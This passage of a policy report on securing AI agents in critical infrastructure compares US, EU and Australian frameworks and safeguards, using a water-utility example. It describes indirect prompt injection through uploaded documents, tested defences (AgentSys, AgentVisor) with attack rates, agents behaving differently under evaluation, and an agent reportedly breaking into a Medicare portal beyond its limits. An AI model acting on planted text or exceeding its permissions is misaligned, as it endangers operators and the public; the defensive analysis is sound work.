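The agencies partly solve this problem with a more precise recommendation that organisations classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The water agency could then rate reading a manual separately from editing an order. Reversibility is a useful addition because staff can correct a false order before anyone carries it out, but they can't recover a PLC diagram once an attacker has copied it.

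The guidance also covers outside tools and recommends continuous evaluation to decide when an agent should gain or lose access. Like the guidance on OT, it has no legal force.

### The missing probabilities in US sector assessments

An October 2023 executive order required nine US federal agencies to assess, within 90 days, AI risks in the critical infrastructure sectors they oversee. They produced 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections.

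The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked whether the assessments included six basic activities. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that no assessment fully covered all six.

| Activity | Result across 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 fully |
| Identify potential risks, including likelihood and impact | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
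| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Most assessments described threats, weaknesses and possible impacts, but only one estimated likelihood. None combined the size of a harm with its probability, which is how GAO defines the level of risk. This made it harder to match safeguards to risks. One assessment mentioned multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable without identifying them.

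The agencies reasonably explained that they had a short deadline and little data on how the sectors used AI or what had gone wrong. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which coordinated the work, had also given them a template that did not include likelihood. Precise probabilities would have been mostly guesswork, as the invented figures for the water agency showed. But even a rough ranking would have identified the tools outsiders could attack most easily, information that California's form also lacks.

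GAO tested whether the assessments were complete, not whether they were accurate. An assessment could receive the top rating for identifying uses of AI and still overlook an important one. None of the six activities specifically involved tracing connections, so even a complete assessment might have missed an escalation path.

DHS and CISA made some improvements in 2024. In April, DHS published safety guidelines for infrastructure owners. In August, CISA issued a new template that matched safeguards to particular uses of AI and suggested percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it did not fully address likelihood. A DHS framework published in November covered impact but left out likelihood. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to fix the remaining gaps and expected to finish by 31 March 2025.

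President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, ending its requirement for annual assessments. GAO still lists its recommendation as open. DHS told GAO that the government had paused a related policy on infrastructure security while reviewing it. As of February 2026, the expected completion date was 31 March 2027, two years later than planned.

Operators have continued to adopt AI in the meantime. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, December 2026) argued that few guardrails had emerged for the most acute risks to infrastructure. It compared the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and warned that fixing problems would become much more expensive once AI was built in.

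### NIST's frameworks and unfinished profiles

The most widely applicable US framework is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is voluntary and covers any organisation that develops or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under it, organisations should document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, manage risks from outside suppliers and review their process periodically. NIST is now revising the framework.

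In July 2024, NIST added a profile that adapts the general framework to generative AI. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Its section on information security describes how attackers can use indirect prompt injection to steal data or run malicious code. Chloe Autio, a consultant quoted in GovCIO Media's *NIST Says Risk Management is Central to Generative AI Adoption*, says generative AI brings in many more outside data and model providers, each with its own risks.

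NIST's Martin Stanley told the same panel that organisations should consider the context in which they use AI as well as what it does. By that test, a document assistant at a water utility deserves more scrutiny than the same assistant at a library. But two assistants at the same utility can have very different access, so context alone doesn't establish an assistant's reach.

NIST has started work on a profile for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes that the profile cover both IT and OT, including old equipment and supply chains. The profile would address the need for predictable behaviour and safe failure, and help operators explain their requirements to vendors. The note, published in April, invites ideas and does not yet contain practices operators could apply.

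Two other projects add AI to security frameworks that organisations already use. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) follows the structure of the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The profile is voluntary, but *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that regulators and people suing over a breach could use it to judge whether an organisation had been careful enough.

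The other project is a series of "control overlays", which adapt NIST SP 800-53, the federal catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI. NIST proposes overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents. NIST (2026) planned to finish the series in 2027 and to release the volume on agents, the systems that can take the most actions, last. California's form already requires agencies to follow the state's settings for SP 800-53, so the state could adopt the overlay for agents without rewriting the form.

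Newer federal documents refer to "super intelligence" or "SI", so they may seem to be about a different subject. NIST adopted the term after an executive order of 29 September 2026 and also uses it for ordinary AI systems. One example is a November draft that classifies attacks on agents and ways to reduce the harm. NIST (2026) is accepting comments on it until 18 December.

### Binding rules for US federal agencies

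Federal agencies have to follow stricter rules for their own AI. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memo, M-25-21, on high-impact AI. An AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect certain interests, including critical infrastructure and public safety.

Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it afterwards and provide human oversight. They must also complete an impact assessment that includes a schedule for reassessment. If the system does not meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. A companion memo, M-25-22, covers purchases from vendors.

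Whether an AI system meets the definition depends on what people or programs do with its output. A system that advises on chlorine at a federal facility would probably qualify. One that only summarises manuals might not, even if it had an unused login to the facility's controls. The memo also doesn't apply to cities and private companies that run their own infrastructure.

### Critical infrastructure in the EU AI Act

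The European Union's AI Act (2024) binds private companies as well as public bodies. Annex III classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example and excludes components meant only for cybersecurity.

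Developers of high-risk systems must consider the probability and severity of harm and keep reviewing the risks throughout a system's life. They must document how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, and reassess it after a substantial modification. These requirements cover much of what California's form leaves out.

These rules apply only to high-risk systems, however, and whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. If a European water company used the assistant that summarises manuals, the assistant would probably not count as high-risk despite its connector to the pumps, so the high-risk rules would not require anyone to document that connector.

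Developers of these infrastructure systems also check their own compliance, with no mandatory outside review. Before using many other kinds of high-risk AI, public bodies must assess how the systems could affect people's fundamental rights, but the Act exempts critical infrastructure systems from this requirement.

Under the Act, the rules for these systems were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. An operator should therefore confirm the current date before assuming that a vendor already has to comply.

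### Whether AI needs its own risk assessment

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that organisations should manage AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. AI runs on ordinary hardware and software, communicates over networks and faces many of the same threats as other IT. CISA (2026) listed this recommendation first when it announced the guidance on agents.

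The LiteLLM and Drift attacks support this view, because a review of the AI model alone would have missed both. A single process also needs fewer staff, which matters to a small utility. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes a draft that goes further by combining risks from AI, OT and suppliers so that executives can compare them with the organisation's other risks.

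An ordinary security process can miss changes that matter only for AI. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) gives an example from CIP-010, a US standard that requires electric utilities to record the configuration of important systems and control changes to it. If a vendor updates a model on its own servers, an AI tool may start behaving differently while the utility's recorded configuration stays the same, so the utility's change review process may never detect the update.

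Testing can also be less reliable, because agents may behave differently during an evaluation. The agencies that recommend using existing frameworks acknowledge this and add that rules designed for human staff don't always work for agents.

Incident plans that assume someone has broken in have a similar gap. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers agents that take significant actions without instruction and break their operator's limits, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into the Australian Medicare portal. The ten voluntary practices build on existing cybersecurity guidance, but the agencies say that such incidents also raise "novel considerations". The delays in reporting the Medicare break-in show the need for clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists as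 an area for future work.

A conventional access review would probably find the assistant's account on the plant's control system, but it might not establish who can add text to the assistant's library or whether the vendor can replace the model without notice. An AI assessment could cover the library and the model but miss the pump connector, as Official A did. If separate teams do the two reviews, each may assume that the other has checked how planted text could affect the pumps.

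A single process with extra questions about AI is therefore the better choice. The guidance on OT supports this, since it puts AI within existing security frameworks but advises security teams to add AI-specific attack techniques. The US bank regulator's approach is similar, although OCC (2026) gives bank examiners a separate framework for AI. That framework has sections on criticality and vendors, and part of it extends the rules that banks already follow for managing risks from models.

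### The frameworks compared

The voluntary guidance focuses more on what a system can access than the binding rules do. The federal memo and the EU AI Act apply their strictest requirements mainly based on a system's output or intended purpose, so those requirements may not cover a tool that has a minor purpose but powerful access.

| Framework | What the AI can reach | Likelihood | Vendors | Reassessment | Binding |
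|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners on AI in OT | Partly, through an inventory and approval of connections | In the definition of risk, but with no scale | Yes, in detail | Regular audits, no set interval | No |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners on agents | Yes, through permissions, tools and links between agents | Yes, for an agent's actions | Yes | Continuous | No |
| US sector assessments audited by GAO | Not among the six activities | In one of 17 | Not among the six activities | Annual until the order was revoked | On federal agencies only |
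| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Indirectly, through context | Yes | Yes | Periodic | No |
| US federal memo M-25-21 | Indirectly, through the effect of outputs | Not explicitly | In companion memo M-25-22 | Yes, on a schedule the agency sets | On federal agencies, with waivers |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, but only for systems classed as high-risk | Yes | Yes | Throughout the system's life | Yes, once the rules apply |
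| California's SIMM 5305-F | Not directly | No | Yes | At renewal or when AI features are added | On state bodies under the governor |

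## Safeguards that break the path

An attacker has to complete every step of an escalation path, so a safeguard at any one step can stop the attack. Agencies still need several safeguards because each kind fails in a different way. A filter that misses planted text doesn't limit which records an assistant can edit. A low maximum on a dosing pump limits the harm from a wrong dose, whatever its source.

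### Keeping attackers from a foothold

The attacker in the water agency example took control of the document assistant by uploading a report. The agency could have had an employee read outside uploads before the assistant did, although the employee might not have seen hidden text. It could also have run two assistants, one that read uploads but had no connectors and another that edited work orders but read only the agency's own manuals. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separating agents by function and controlling what passes between them. Without those controls, a summary of an upload could carry the planted text to the assistant that edits work orders.

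The agency recommends keeping out malicious components with an approved list of tools and versions that staff check regularly. The LiteLLM attack showed that the version matters as much as the name. But a pinned version misses security fixes, so someone has to review new releases and update the list.

### Two tested defences against prompt injection

Researchers have also tried to limit what planted text can do once an agent has retrieved it. Two defences published in 2026 keep that text away from the model that makes or checks decisions.

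AgentSys, developed by Wen and colleagues, divides the work between a main agent and short-lived workers. Before using a tool, the main agent specifies the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A worker reads the tool's full output and fills in those fields, which are all the main agent sees. If the worker tries to take an action with outside effects, such as sending a message, another model that never sees the tool's output compares the request with the user's original task. If that model rejects the request, the software removes anything in the tool's output that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

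*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a checking model between an unmodified agent and its tools. The checker receives the user's request and a cleaned record of earlier actions, but not the retrieved documents. It checks whether the agent's role allows the tool, whether the action serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match. If an action fails any of these checks, the checker returns the reason and the agent revises the action once. The application then runs the revised action without checking it again.

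Both teams used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with 629 attack cases. The table compares their results for the same type of planted text, which was the most effective against an undefended agent in the AgentVisor tests.

| | AgentSys | AgentVisor |
|---|---|---|
| Model running the agent | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| Attack success without the defence | 30.66% | 45.14% |
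| Attack success with the defence | 0.78% | 0.69% |
| Tasks completed when nobody attacked, without the defence | 63.54% | 85.00% |
| Tasks completed when nobody attacked, with the defence | 64.36% | 85.00% |
| Extra cost | About four times as much text for models to process | About 1.4 times the delay, up to 2.3 times during an attack |

Across all their tests, Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65% and an average drop in usefulness of 1.45 percentage points. The tests covered seven types of hand-written attack and included 4,900 direct injection cases from a different set of tasks.

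The AgentSys tests gave attackers much more opportunity to adapt than the AgentVisor tests did. Wen and colleagues wrote an attack on AgentSys aimed at the form that workers fill in, and it succeeded in 1.43% of cases. They also used an automated attacker that revised its text after each failure, which succeeded in 2.06% of cases overall and 6.94% of banking tasks. The AgentVisor team tried only fixed texts aimed at the checker, such as an instruction to ignore the security check, and none worked. They did not test attacks in which a program searches for effective wording. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, attackers who could revise their text did far better than those who could not. The low attack success rate against AgentVisor is therefore weaker evidence of protection than the 2.06% for AgentSys.

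Results may also not carry over from one model to another, so an agency should test a defence with the model it uses. Both teams tested spotlighting, a simpler defence that marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded slightly more often with spotlighting (35.22%) than with no defence. With GPT-4o, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 45.14% to 0.28%, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

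Neither design deals well with false data. If an AgentSys form has a field for the chlorine dose, the field will accept 50 litres as readily as 20. AgentVisor could detect a dose that differed from the one an engineer had typed. But if the engineer had asked the assistant to look up the dose in a manual, AgentVisor's checker would have nothing to compare it with, because it cannot see the manual.

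### Segmentation and its limits

California's form advises agencies to match a system's safeguards to its importance and to segment their networks. Segmentation limits which machines can exchange data.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State, says segmentation is often the main line of defence in OT. It also notes that segmentation can fail if staff set up a network zone wrongly or write access rules that allow too much. Even an air gap, a complete physical separation between networks, fails if someone carries an infected USB stick across it. The agencies therefore advise operators to keep checking and enforcing their network boundaries after setting them up.

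They also advise operators to keep office and plant login systems separate, so that an attacker who controls the office directory doesn't also gain control of the plant.

Operators can divide the plant network further by separating the safety system from the ordinary controllers, so that an attacker who controls a pump cannot also disable its emergency shutdown. Some equipment lets operators set permissions for individual values inside a PLC. For example, they could let a monitoring program read a pump's speed but not change it.

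### One-way and brokered transfer

Suppose the water agency wants an AI system in its office network to predict pump failures. NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies, describes how to supply the data without opening a route into the plant. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate recommend a similar design for AI. Combining their advice gives these steps:

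1. The historian inside the plant collects sensor readings.
2. The plant sends a copy of the readings to another historian in the DMZ, the buffer between the plant and the office. The plant always starts the transfer.
3. Software at this staging point checks that the data have the expected format and values, rejects anything else and records what passed through.
4. The AI system logs in to the copy and reads it. It has no login for the plant's own historian.
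5. The AI system sends its prediction to an engineer, who decides whether to act on it.

A data diode can enforce the direction of the transfer. Its hardware physically lets data travel only one way, so nobody can open a return route by changing a setting.

An outsider sometimes needs to reach the equipment, for example when a vendor repairs a controller. NCSC recommends a brokered connection, in which the vendor logs in to a gateway in the DMZ and the gateway relays the session to the plant. The agency can open this connection for a booked repair and close it afterwards. The gateway becomes an obvious target, so the agency has to keep it updated and require strong authentication.

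One-way transfer cannot stop false advice from reaching the plant through a person. An attacker who controls the AI system could make it report that a healthy pump is about to fail. If the engineer believes the report and shuts the pump down, the attacker has affected the plant even though no data passed back through the diode. To catch the false report, the engineer would have to check the pump independently, perhaps by measuring its vibration.

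The copied readings can also leak, and an attacker could use them to plan an attack. Updates still have to enter the plant, often on removable media, which CISA considers a significant route for attackers.

An agency that later wants the AI system to adjust the pumps itself could add a second diode pointing into the plant, but the two diodes together would form an ordinary two-way connection. NCSC advises against this design if it relies on software inside the plant to process untrusted data, because an attacker could exploit a flaw in that software.

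### Short-lived credentials and checks on each action

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using a central service to check every request an agent makes and issuing credentials that expire when a job is finished. An attacker who stole such a credential would usually find it already expired.

Expiring credentials alone would not have stopped the attack on the water agency's work orders, because the assistant was a confused deputy using its own valid credential. The credential also has to permit only what the task requires. When an engineer asks about a pump, the assistant might receive permission to read that pump's documents for five minutes. Planted text could still make the model request a change to a work order, but the maintenance system would refuse it. If the engineer asked for a new work order, the assistant would need permission to write one, and planted text could still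 corrupt that order.

Strict access rules can also be dangerous if they lock out an operator during an emergency. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests "break-glass" accounts, which bypass the normal controls for a limited time. Attackers would also want these accounts, so NCSC says any attempt to use one should trigger the security team's most serious alarm.

### The water agency's risk with safeguards

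In the earlier calculation, two paths to disrupting water treatment each had a 0.003 chance of success in a year, for a total of about 0.006. Suppose the agency replaces the assistant's standing token with short-lived credentials. This cuts the chance that an attacker can reuse the credential from 0.5 to 0.05. Path one becomes

0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0003.

The path through the plug-in vendor is still open, so the total is

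1 − (1 − 0.0003)(1 − 0.003) ≈ 0.0033.

The agency has made path one ten times safer but has cut its total risk by less than half. More work on it would achieve very little, because closing it completely would only reduce the total risk to 0.003.

The next priority is the plug-in's account on the remote-access server. If the agency enables that account only during booked sessions, the chance that it lets an attacker in might fall from 0.4 to 0.04. The probability of path two would then also fall to 0.0003.

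| Safeguards | Path one | Path two | Total | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.006 | About 1 in 170 |
| Short-lived credentials for the assistant | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.0033 | About 1 in 300 |
| The same, and a restricted plug-in account | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | About 1 in 1,700 |
| Only engineering limits that make the last step ten times harder | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | About 1 in 1,700 |
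| All of these | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.00006 | About 1 in 17,000 |

Both paths end with an attacker using the remote-access server to disrupt treatment, so limits in the plant reduce the risk from both. They would also help against a path the agency had not found. Removing the assistant's connector and the plug-in's account would close these two paths but not any others.

All the reductions are invented, like the original figures. The calculation also assumes that the assistant and the plug-in use separate credentials.

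### Approval, engineering limits and manual operation

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a person approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent could classify a dangerous action as routine. At the water agency, any order that changes a chemical dose would need approval. The approver should see the old dose, the new dose and the page the new one came from, because someone who sees only the assistant's summary can't detect a false number.

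Engineering limits still work when the approver is careless. When the assistant recommended 50 litres of chlorine solution instead of 20, a pump limited to 30 litres would have kept the water at 3 milligrams of chlorine per litre instead of 5. But the plant might need more than 30 litres when the river is unusually dirty. For those days, the agency could keep a spare pump that staff have to start by hand.

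CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate recommend that any process using AI be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Staff need practice for this to work, and the SANS survey suggests that few organisations could fully sustain manual operations for long. An agency could switch off its AI tools for a shift every few months to find out what staff can still do without them.

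### Old equipment

Many controllers are decades old and cannot check who sent a command. Installing security software on them may be impossible or void the warranty, and even a routine network scan can take some offline. CISA acknowledges many of these limits, saying that a blanket application of IT-style zero trust to operational technology (OT) is "neither reasonable nor feasible".

The agencies recommend putting controls around the old device. A technician might have to enter a second login factor at the remote-access server because the controller behind it cannot require one. A modern gateway can encrypt and authenticate traffic before passing it to the old device. NCSC regards segmentation around obsolete equipment as temporary and says operators should set a timeline for replacing the equipment, but a small utility may not be able to afford a replacement for years.

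The objection applies much less to the AI end of the path, because the water agency's assistant, its service account and its maintenance system are all modern IT. The agency can restrict them this month, however old its PLCs are.

### Reviewers who approve too readily

Reviewers can tire of harmless requests, as operators tire of false alarms. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

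If an agent requests 200 approvals a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take 100 minutes and leave no time to check sources. If only ten actions need approval, the reviewer can spend ten minutes on each in the same time. An agency that requires approval for every action may therefore get less protection than one that requires it only for serious actions.

The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that several AI agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. This saves staff time, but one poisoned document can mislead several agents at once. Even a careful reviewer will miss some false records, which is a good reason to have engineering limits as well.

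### What strict limits cost

Restricting what an agent can do can make it safer but less useful. Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with two stricter defences, CaMeL and IsolateGPT, which both stopped every attack in the main test. Without an attack, agents completed 29.97% of their tasks with CaMeL and 6.25% with IsolateGPT, compared with 63.54% with no defence. AgentSys caused no such loss, so strong protection does not always make an agent less useful, but it does require more computing.

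Restricting an AI assistant's permissions can leave more work for staff. If the water agency removes the assistant's right to edit work orders, engineers have to write the orders themselves. CISA warns that if temporary access takes too long to get, staff may turn to unapproved tools, which their agency cannot monitor.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks, expanding an agent's access gradually, and being ready to withdraw that access if something goes wrong.

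This reply is convincing for any agent with a path to the plant, because saving a few minutes on each work order cannot justify even a small risk to a town's drinking water. It is less convincing for a tool that reformats public documents and has no useful credentials, because strict controls would take up staff time and prevent almost no harm. An agency has to know what each tool can reach to tell the two apart.

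### Logging, shutdown and recovery

Some attacks will get past every safeguard, so an agency also needs to detect them and undo the damage. The water agency's logs should record what the assistant read, which tools it used and what it changed. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise giving the AI its own identity in the logs, so that an investigator can tell its actions from those of employees and other machines. The assistant should not be able to write to the logs or delete them, because an attacker who controlled it could then destroy the evidence. Logs from the plant should go to a system that is outside the plant network and cannot control the plant.

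CISA describes two ways to detect problems in these records. Monitoring software can learn what normal activity looks like and report deviations. This suits industrial systems because they repeat the same actions, but software trained only in winter might flag normal summer operation as an attack. Engineers can also define the valid range for each value. An alarm set at 25 litres of chlorine solution would catch a dose of 50 litres no matter who ordered it, though they would need to set a minimum too, to catch doses that are too low.

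Switching off a compromised assistant may not stop an attacker who has already copied its tokens, as in the Context.ai case. The water agency would also have to cancel the assistant's credentials and stop any false orders that staff had not yet carried out.

Disconnecting the plant is a bigger decision because the plant may depend on outside systems for something essential. CISA advises operators to decide in advance when to disconnect and who may do it, review the plan at least quarterly, and test it at least once a year. The right response depends on what the attacker has reached. If the attacker is in the safety system, stopping production may cost money but protect people, while the plant can probably keep running if the attacker has only a disconnected engineering computer.

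Good segmentation gives an operator more choices in an emergency. According to the NCSC, a site with an undivided network may have to cut every outside connection, while one with separate controlled connections can block a single compromised vendor. A plant that sends readings out through a data diode may be able to keep that link open, so staff elsewhere can still monitor the plant.

Recovery depends on copies made before the attack. CISA recommends backing up a controller's program, its list of inputs and outputs, and its starting values. Staff also need licensed engineering software on site to reload these backups. They should test the backups regularly, because some old devices produce incomplete ones.

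To restore the assistant, the agency would need copies of the assistant's software, settings and memory that are known to be clean. It would also have to search the document library for copies of the planted text, including any in summaries the assistant wrote. If staff restored a backup made after the contractor's upload, they would restore the hidden instructions too. Correcting the work orders would be easier, provided no operator had already acted on them. The agency would also have to plan its defences assuming an attacker has the PLC diagrams.
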